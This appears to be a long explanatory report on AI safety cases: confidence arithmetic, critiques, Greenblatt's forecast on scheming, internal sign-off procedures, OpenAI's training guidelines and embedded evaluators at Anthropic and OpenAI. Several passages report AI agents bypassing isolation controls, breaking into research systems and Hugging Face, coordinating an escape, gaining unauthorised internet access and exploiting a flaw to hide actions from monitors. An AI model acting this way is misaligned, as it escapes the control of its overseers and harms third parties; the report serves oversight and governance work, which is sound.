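Suppose a conclusion depends on five premises, all of them necessary, and the reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the premises are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%.

Premises in a safety case are often related, so the true figure may differ. Imagine 100 possible situations, with each premise false in five of them:

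| How the doubts are related | Situations in which some premise is false | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | 25 | 75% |
| They are independent | About 23 | About 77% |
| They always coincide | 5 | 95% |

If a conclusion follows from five premises and a reviewer has 5% doubt about each, the reviewer should be at least 75% sure of the conclusion, because the doubts add up to 25%. To be 99% sure of the conclusion when the five premises are independent, the reviewer must be about 99.8% sure of each one.

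Barrett and colleagues ran this calculation on their shutdown claim with invented inputs, which gave 48% confidence in detection, 81% in the revision of the safety case and 56% in the model's removal. Multiplying these gives about 22% overall, but the guaranteed minimum is zero because the doubts add up to more than 100%. With side-claims included, the fragment has seven components. To reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, the reviewer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component, and the fragment is only a small part of a complete safety case. Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future.

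Two separate arguments for the same claim can justify more confidence than one. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a model cannot carry out a sabotage plan and 90% sure that monitors would stop it if it tried. If the arguments fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1%, so confidence that sabotage will be prevented rises to 99%. But a model that can hide its abilities from testers may also be able to hide its actions from monitors. If the same hidden skill would defeat both arguments, confidence stays at 90%.

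Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend simply multiplying the confidences of premises as a general method, because the result depends so much on how the premises combine to support the conclusion. They show that three supporting claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80% can give anything from 55% to 99.7% confidence in the conclusion. However, they conclude that multiplication is correct for the shutdown claim, since each step depends on the success of the one before.

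Confidence in a case is also different from the risk that the system poses. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two with the formula

R = p × R₁ + (1 − p) × R₂

where p is the probability that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is correct, and R₂ is the risk if it is not. Suppose a case concludes that the yearly risk of catastrophe is one in 10,000, the reviewer is 95% sure of the argument, and the risk would be one in 100 if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about six in 10,000, and more than four fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Making the system look safer on paper would barely change this figure, whereas a better argument could reduce it a great deal.

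### Do the numbers mean anything?

In 2017, Graydon and Holloway published the best-known objection to such calculations. They examined 12 published methods for putting a number on confidence, changed the inputs in the methods' own examples, and found that every method could produce implausible results. In one example, which Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce, the argument is that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

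Graydon and Holloway also showed that the layout of an argument can change the calculated confidence. Averaging two claims held with 95% and 50% confidence gives 72.5%, but dividing the stronger claim into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They concluded that these methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

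Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the methods fail because they use one number to measure both the logic of a case and its strength. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers check the logic first, and a premise with 0.01% confidence would not pass. They call the example of the ten parts contrived, since a smaller part of the evidence would normally deserve less confidence than the whole.

This answers the extreme examples well. It is less convincing when reviewers have accepted a premise that deserves 80% confidence instead of 95%, because the logic check would not reveal the difference. Graydon and Holloway also complained that proponents illustrate their methods with examples and seldom test them through experiments or historical studies. Bloomfield and Rushby also illustrate their new method with examples.

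Practitioners are mostly sceptical of quantitative methods. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) covers the main approaches, and Barrett and colleagues report the results of interviews with 19 practitioners. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, and five had no clear opinion. A simpler alternative is to report how many known defeaters the writers have resolved, such as eight out of ten. This count doesn't show whether the remaining two are trivial or fatal, and a writer could improve it by adding defeaters that are easy to resolve.

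The calculations are most useful for comparing parts of one case. In the shutdown example, raising confidence in detection from 48% to 90% would raise confidence in the conclusion from 22% to 41%, while making the revision step certain would raise it only to 27%, so the company should work on detection first. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute values carry little significance, and a board should not release a model just because a diagram shows 95%. They would put any figure a regulator requires, such as a ceiling on monthly risk, in the top claim and have the developer argue for it directly.

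### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, objects that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because someone whose task is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins cite her as a stronger critic than the many people who only question whether safety cases are worth their cost.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept the danger and designed much of Assurance 2.0 to counter it. It makes writers consider that they may be wrong by having them search for defeaters, write a counter-case and ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby also regard outside reviewers as a good defence, but note that their reviews are usually occasional and mostly come late in the work. The methods in Assurance 2.0 still depend on the writers' effort. A team under pressure to release a model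 can list 30 weak defeaters, refute them all and leave out the one that worries its own engineers.

The Nimrod Review (2009), Haddon-Cave's report on the loss of an RAF Nimrod, criticised the aircraft's safety case as a paperwork exercise. A reviewer can check an AI case for the same failure. The case probably had little influence on safety if the developer changed nothing in the model, its safeguards or its release plan while writing it, or if every recorded defeater turned out to be mistaken.

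Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases can avoid paper safety by being based on risk management throughout a system's life. They criticise AI researchers for departing from this in several ways. One proposal would divide the safety case into separate ones, such as one for pretraining alone, although decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. It also treats arguments about a company's culture as relevant mainly to weak systems, whereas Feakins and colleagues argue that the need for a safe organisation grows with a model's capability. OpenAI's failure to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face supports their view.

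Feakins and colleagues' criticism of risk cases is weaker. Clymer and colleagues had suggested that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. But the counter-cases in Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 also set an opposing argument beside the developer's, and Bloomfield and Rushby come from the same assurance tradition as the York critics. Giving reviewers an opposing argument seems worthwhile, whether it is called a risk case or a counter-case.

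### Greenblatt's forecast

Even a careful developer may be unable to make a strong enough case. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if companies within four years built AI that outperforms top human experts, they would have a less than 20% chance of succeeding in making high-assurance safety cases for it. He used "high assurance" to mean something like a total existential risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

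His first reason is that the company would have to secure its model weights against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and he thought no company was likely to manage this in four years.

Greenblatt's second reason is scheming. Even if all the evidence from tests and research turned out favourable, which he considered unlikely, he would still put the chance of scheming at around 3%. Reaching 0.25% would then take a further twelvefold reduction. Restrictions and monitoring might provide some of that, but he saw perhaps a 40% chance that the company could not achieve even a tenfold reduction this way at a cost it could bear.

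On optimistic assumptions, Greenblatt estimated that AI systems might add the equivalent of six years of safety research before the most powerful models arrived. About five of those years would come from systems capable enough to need a safety case themselves, since they could sabotage the research if they were scheming.

Greenblatt also expected companies to go ahead without a high-assurance case, because waiting for one could take many years and would ruin a company's competitive position unless its rivals had to wait too. He thought that a company more responsible than its rivals should often continue, since it could use its models to reduce the danger from the others. He therefore preferred work that estimates the risk or produces evidence of danger clear enough to persuade outsiders.

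A calculation by Barrett and colleagues supports his pessimism. If a single false premise led to catastrophe, a case with seven independent premises would need about 99.96% confidence in each to keep the risk below 0.25%. In practice a false premise would often do no harm, so the confidence required is lower, but nobody can currently justify confidence close to that in claims about a model's goals.

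Feakins and colleagues replied to Greenblatt in 2026, mainly addressing his complaint that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and his view that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They argue that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so his complaint applies only to the version that AI researchers have adopted. This answers the complaint well but does little to rebut the forecast. A developer that starts its case earlier can correct more mistakes, but it still has to keep out the best-resourced states and find convincing evidence that its model isn't scheming.

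OpenAI's description of full safety cases as an aspiration is close to what Greenblatt expected. His four-year forecast runs until 2029, though, and a regulator that held every company to the same rule could change the incentives on which it is based. In the meantime, a developer that can support only 80% confidence could publish that figure and the doubts that account for most of the remaining 20%. This would give outsiders much of the risk analysis that Greenblatt wanted.

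## When the case is due and who signs it inside the company

An offshore operator must have an accepted safety case before it runs a platform. AI models have no equally clear starting date. A model takes actions on computers during training, the company's staff may use it for months before customers do, and some models never reach customers. The company has to decide which of these steps must wait for a safety case and who can refuse permission.

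### Four possible deadlines

| When the case is due | What it can catch in time | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training starts or continues | Weak sandboxes, escape or sabotage during training | Abilities and habits that appear later in the run | Idle hardware |
| Before internal deployment | Sabotage of the company's code and research, misuse by insiders | Harm during training and testing | Slower research |
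| Before release | Misuse by customers | Anything that happens inside the company first | Lost revenue |
| On a fixed schedule | Slow changes, such as better tools and new jailbreaks | Sudden changes between two dates | Staff time, even when little has changed |

At the earliest deadline, the developer has little evidence to offer. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists what a company could disclose before a frontier run begins: the expected dates and computing power, a description of the training data, the capability it expects, and its plan for tracking risks during the run. Apart from the data, these are forecasts and plans. A case at this stage has to rest mainly on the sandbox and the monitoring, because there is no model to test yet.

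The company can renew the case during the run. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* describes a rule in OpenAI's first safety framework that called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred this to Anthropic's interval, which was then a fourfold increase. It cited evidence that the ability to learn from examples in the prompt had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, and reasoned that a dangerous change might need only a threefold increase. An increase of that size could fall entirely between two tests if the developer tests only at every quadrupling, but not if it tests at every doubling.

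Frequent reviews delay training if it stops for each one. With three-day reviews on days 30 and 60, a 90-day run would finish six days late. The company can avoid the delay by training during the reviews, but it would then train without an up-to-date case for three days each time.

Fixed review dates alone are poorly suited to AI. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three could appear between annual reviews.

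A deadline at release is still worth having. In September OpenAI dropped a planned release, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). But cancelling a release does not remove the model from the company's own computers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not yet a product. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of the models' hacking ability. The models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

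A case due at release would have come too late, and so might one due at internal deployment, since the models were still being tested. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company's employees had already made many safety decisions by then. They had decided how to test an unreleased model of unknown ability and whether to supervise it. Later they had to decide what to do about models that were coordinating an escape, and how soon to resume after a partial repair. Each decision relied on some claim about safety. The claim that the model could safely run without monitoring was wrong, and a reviewer might have challenged it if someone had been required to write it down.

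OpenAI's framework for Californian and European law would not have filled the gap, because it applies to models the company has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal use, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight.

The incident suggests adding a fifth deadline, before any test of dangerous capabilities with reduced safeguards. At that point the model has unusual freedom to do harm, and the testers do not yet know how capable it is. The case could be short, because it would only have to show that the sandbox and monitoring can contain a model much stronger than the testers expect.

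OpenAI responded by pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. According to Constantin, the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning for models intended for deployment and put its largest frontier run on hold. In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

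### OpenAI's procedure for a training run

OpenAI published its training guidelines on 28 September, at about the time it announced this second pause. A Chinese financial journalist, 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives a full account of them. They apply before a company starts or continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run:

1. The training team writes a case that covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring.
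2. Another team member writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. The leaders in charge of the run answer for the case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.
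5. Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
6. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could undermine the case, the company activates a plan to pause every affected run.

The part on alignment training has to explain how the company checks its data and graders, and how it finds exercises in which a model could score well by cheating. The company also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. For containment, red-teamers keep attacking the sandbox and the research systems around it, and the company stores records of its agents' actions in a form nobody can alter.

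OpenAI wants a monitoring system that misses very little of the known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. Constantin reports that the company's new monitors add about a fifth to the computing cost and are designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff then had an hour to respond, agents could act for 90 minutes before the pause, so the sandbox would have to hold for at least that long without help from the monitors.

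The dissenting report resembles a counter-case in Assurance 2.0, and its separate assessment makes it more useful than a list of complaints. If the team puts the chance of an escape at 0.1% and the dissenter puts it at 2%, the leaders can ask what explains the difference. But few people want to block a run that close colleagues have worked on for months, so a company would do better to choose the dissenter from another department.

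The individual veto is much stricter than a majority vote. If each of three leaders independently has a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 50% of the time. The veto also produces more false alarms. If each leader independently objects to 5% of sound cases, the veto stops about 14% of them and a majority vote fewer than 1%. For a run that could end in catastrophe, the extra delay seems worth accepting. The advantage shrinks if all three leaders rely on the same summary. Two of the three also lead research, so the veto's value depends heavily on whether the head of safety can refuse a run without risking their job.

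Performance reviews give leaders a reason to take the case seriously but also to play incidents down. OpenAI's rules for investigations partly offset this. Staff can request the original transcripts and samples of the misaligned model's output. Investigators look for the cause, for example by repeating the training with one ingredient removed. The company then publishes the findings, and it notifies affected outsiders as soon as possible. A second Chinese account, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), adds that a developer should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model. If the model wrote training data for other models or graded them, its faults may have spread to them.

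There is little public evidence of how the procedure works. OpenAI said in September that it was implementing the recommendations and expected to change them. Training resumed on 1 October, three days after publication, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before that, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, which fits the guidelines on containment. The article does not mention a dissenting report or a decision by the senior reviewers. OpenAI could make the procedure far more credible by publishing one completed case and the dissent from it, with the secrets removed.

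BNN Bloomberg also reports that, in a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. A discovery like this should set off the pause plan, and any case that relied on those monitors would have needed re-examining. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

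David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He says OpenAI hurries from one launch to the next without enough time to be careful. The company replies that its safety and security work is still improving. Robinson's objection also applies to the new procedure, because a dissenter with two days to write and leaders who expect to approve could complete every step without stopping a run. A record of runs that leaders had refused or delayed would be better evidence than the guidelines.

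### Sign-off at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

*All the lab's AI safety plans* compares the labs' 2025 arrangements. At Google DeepMind, when a model reached an alert threshold, corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust & Compliance Council reviewed and approved the company's response plan. Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to the company's leadership and to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

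Google DeepMind's process brings a model before a council only if a test detects a dangerous ability, so a model whose dangerous ability goes undetected is never reviewed this way. The words "such as" also leave open which council would decide. Anthropic moves the hardest decisions further from the people who built the model, but a board cannot examine every training run in detail. OpenAI's guidelines leave the decision to leaders who know the work and can act within hours, though those leaders also want the run to succeed.

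A company could combine these strengths by having its leaders sign each case and tell the board about every veto and every dissent they overrule. At OpenAI, a nonprofit also sits above the executives. Not For Private Gain notes that state attorneys general secured commitments from the company about such decisions, and argues that the nonprofit must ultimately answer for the July incident.

### An internal auditor

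A board that relies on managers' reports cannot easily tell whether staff follow the procedure. Gomez and colleagues, at the London group Arcadia Impact, propose that AI developers set up an internal audit function like those at listed companies and banks. The auditors would work for the company but report directly to its board. They would check whether the company's controls work in general, whereas a dissenter attacks one safety case.

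Gomez and colleagues compare audits at three levels. Audits of the model, such as checks on whether its filters work, give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, delay releases the most, and go out of date fastest because attackers keep finding new jailbreaks. Audits of the surrounding systems, including access controls, logs and monitoring, cost less and stay valid for longer. Audits of governance, such as who can halt a release, are the cheapest and most durable.

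A systems audit looks like the best value for catching a failure like the one in July. An auditor with ordinary IT training could compare the list of models in use with the list of monitored models and notice that one was missing from the second. That check could run continuously, while a yearly audit might be enough for the rules on who can halt a release.

The company also has to choose between its own auditors, who can see secrets with less risk of a leak, and an outside firm, which is more independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mix, where a chief audit executive inside the company brings in specialists and decides how much each may see. They noted in 2025 that outside checks largely ignored models used internally before release. Embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with access close to an employee's, have since begun to address that gap. An internal auditor would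 still be useful for routine checks, provided the board acts on bad news even when a powerful founder disagrees.

### Cases that reopen themselves

Leaders sign a safety case based on the facts at the time, and *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a system for keeping it up to date afterwards. The system uses safety performance indicators, a tool borrowed from self-driving car safety. Each indicator is a measurement tied to one claim, with a limit beyond which the claim is no longer supported. Software links the claims to their evidence and, when a measurement passes its limit, flags every part of the argument that depends on it. People then revise the case. The paper demonstrates the method on a safety case template for cyberattack.

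For a training run, a few indicators might look like this (the limits are invented):

| Claim | Indicator | Reading that reopens the case |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox holds the model. | Escapes by red-team agents | One success |
| The monitors see what agents do. | Share of agent actions that the monitors checked | Below 99.9% |
| Staff respond in time. | Time taken to acknowledge an urgent alert | More than one hour |
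| The model cannot attack well-protected systems. | Score on a private hacking test | Above 30% |

If the monitors checked only 97% of actions one week, the claim about monitoring would fail. The broader claim that staff could stop an escape would also fail, because they would have to see the escape to stop it. The company would have to pause the run or find another argument for continuing it. In July 2026, the indicator for the unmonitored model would have read zero from the start.

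The limits need careful tuning. If 50 independent indicators each have a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, staff would face at least one false alarm in about 39% of weeks and might learn to ignore the alarms. Indicators also cover only the dangers that somebody thought to measure. For the worst harms, the first clear sign could be the catastrophe itself. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the quality of the original argument is still especially important for severe risks. The method is therefore best at detecting when a known assumption has stopped being true.

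### A shared limit on capability

A company that stops to repair its case may fall behind competitors that don't. OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". On 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed a remedy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree to limit how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) becomes relative to people.

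*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company should have to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold. Each threshold would in effect be an industry-wide deadline for a safety case. Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

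To place the thresholds, they favour perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it a week earlier, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The formula is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

where N is the number of words (or parts of words) in a test text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th one before seeing it. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a model that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower scores are better, so a company would need to prove its safeguards before it trained a model to score below an agreed number. The measure is cheap, and it usually changes smoothly as models improve, which would let companies see a threshold coming.

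Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The last and most serious objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to the limit could therefore spend its spare computing power on reinforcement learning and build a more dangerous model with the same score. OpenAI's September guidelines require a case for these same reinforcement learning runs. A company could also easily game the score, since a little extra training could make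 a model slightly worse at predicting the test text without affecting its other skills.

Kaplan works for a competitor, but his objections hold regardless. Perplexity could still be one of several measures, alongside tests of hacking and of long independent work, any of which would trigger a safety case. But it could not show that a model below the threshold is safe.

The proposal also lacks the provisions that would make it binding. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Until somebody settles these points, each company will decide for itself when a case is due, subject to any legal requirements in its country.

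## Choosing the outside reviewers and their powers

The leaders who sign a safety case usually want the model to succeed, and internal auditors work for the same company. Outside reviewers have less reason to want a favourable conclusion, but they depend on the company for almost all their evidence. Whoever arranges a review has to decide what the reviewers may see, who pays them, what they may publish and whether anyone must act on their findings.

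### Five kinds of reviewer

Commissioned experts carry out a defined task, such as testing how much a model knows about viruses, and then leave. Embedded assessors work inside the company for weeks or months. Accredited auditors would check a company against a published standard, after some authority had certified them as competent. An industry standards body would write such a standard and might also inspect its members. A government can review models through a specialist institute such as AISI, or through a regulator with legal powers.

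The rows on auditors and a standards body describe proposals, not established practice.

| Reviewer | Expertise | Access | Who pays | Who appoints | Right to publish | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned experts | Deep in one subject | What the task needs | Often the company | Company | Often needs approval | None |
| Embedded assessors | Strong on testing and misalignment | Internal tools, records and some staff | Evaluator, donors or company | Company | Findings, minus redactions | None |
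| Accredited auditors | Strong on procedure, still learning about AI | Set by the standard | Company | Company, from an approved list | A formal opinion | Only if a law or customers insist on a clean opinion |
| Industry standards body | Borrowed from members | What members agree to | Members | Members | Set by its rules | Only if members agree to obey |
| Government | Uneven, but includes classified knowledge | Set by law or agreement | Taxpayers or a levy | Government | Set by law | Yes, if a law grants it |

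Many of the people with the most experience in testing for scheming are employed by AI companies or small nonprofits, and the nonprofits have no authority to stop anything. A government can have that authority but has to hire or borrow the experts. No type of reviewer in the table combines expertise, deep access and power, so a workable system probably needs more than one.

Commissioned testing has the longest record. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of scheming, hacking, laboratory planning and long autonomous tasks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the nearly finished model come too late, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Much of the risk also depends on procedures around the model. Testing the model alone cannot show,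 for example, whether the company's monitors cover every deployment.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessments can complement a company's own safety processes but cannot replace them. It considers them especially useful for models near a dangerous capability threshold and for highly specialised or classified subjects, where the company may lack the data or expertise. This is a reasonable account of who should do the daily safety work, but it doesn't address what happens when the outside assessors and the company disagree.

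Deeper access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, drew on 39 experts to build a matrix of the security risks of each type of outside access. Even careful evaluators face these risks. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a large amount of its credit. In May they tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that holds the secrets of four AI companies is an attractive target, and its security budget is probably smaller than any of theirs.

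### Anthropic's terms for METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The pledge, quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), says that evaluators should verify that a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work.

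The fullest press account is 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, desks, and roughly the same access to tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. It encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture (internal design) of its models. It argues that the architecture seldom matters to a risk assessment and that a leak would be damaging, since evaluators also work with its competitors. When the architecture does matter, Anthropic staff can share it with explicit internal approval. The six work under an enforceable contract, and METR keeps them separate from its other employees, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects.

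Anthropic divides its evaluators into three tiers, and only METR has reached the highest:

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What a narrow study needs, as Anthropic decides | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Findings without approval, after any redactions in set categories, and an opinion on whether the redactions were justified |
| 3 | Nearly what employees see, including training and the safeguards in operation | The same as in tier 2 |

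Anthropic cannot veto a METR report, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, such as details that would reproduce Anthropic's confidential intellectual property. Anthropic also makes the final decision on whether a detail belongs to one of those categories. METR keeps the right to say how much access it had.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from early November, shows how much redaction can matter. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the categories it had described in October. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and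 could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could increase the danger. But outside readers of the report have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most. A second qualified reviewer could check the same evidence without anyone publishing it. An independent arbiter could also decide disputed redactions, so that the company under review no longer rules on its own requests.

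Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Anthropic's published terms give METR enough access to discover a problem and enough freedom to announce that it found one, but they do not oblige Anthropic to change anything, and Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR is too small and too close to the company to check it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

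### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The first assessments cover models in training and internal use, and OpenAI presents them as a complement to its safety cases.

| Assessor | Main question | Terms |
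|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models secretly work against their developers, and would the safeguards notice? | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | METR sets its own priorities within that run. A further assessment of the monitors is provisionally agreed. |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks? | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
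| Goodfire | What do a model's internal states reveal about problems in training? | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the claims that Apollo will examine: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Safety cases make claims like these about a model's dispositions, so Apollo's work could test a real argument claim by claim.

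The agreements limit what assessors can publish about conversations with staff. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a weekend, Apollo could report it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo verified it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal weakened Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company control over undocumented testimony. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

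Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest set of terms for outside review. Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from training and tests, and safety case documents. OpenAI approves each person on the team and decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

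Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because the July break-in involved an unreleased model. The committee does receive the unredacted findings. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee is supposed to have an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the power to halt a release. If that is right, the full report at least reaches people who can act on it, though the public would have to infer its contents from their decisions.

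Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

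A narrow assignment can still produce strong evidence on one claim. Outsiders may learn more about a single training run from METR's study of it than from a general tour of the company. But assessors who see only what they request will struggle to find a problem that nobody has thought to ask about. An outsider might learn from casual messages and unscheduled conversations, for example, that staff had stopped trusting a monitor. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls well short of Altman's pledge, and both judgements seem right.

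### Who pays, and who knows whom

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern, that do no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no payment contingent on their findings. They also want companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. The letter does not forbid ordinary fees. Anthropic defines independence more strictly in one respect, saying that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally.

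The arrangements in place in autumn 2026 meet these conditions to different degrees. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It has also received free access and tokens from AI companies for evaluation and research. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for evaluation work because the pooled or government funding it would prefer does not exist. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years, so Accenture would have far more to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic than the fee for one report.

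Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a supplier than to an independent judge.

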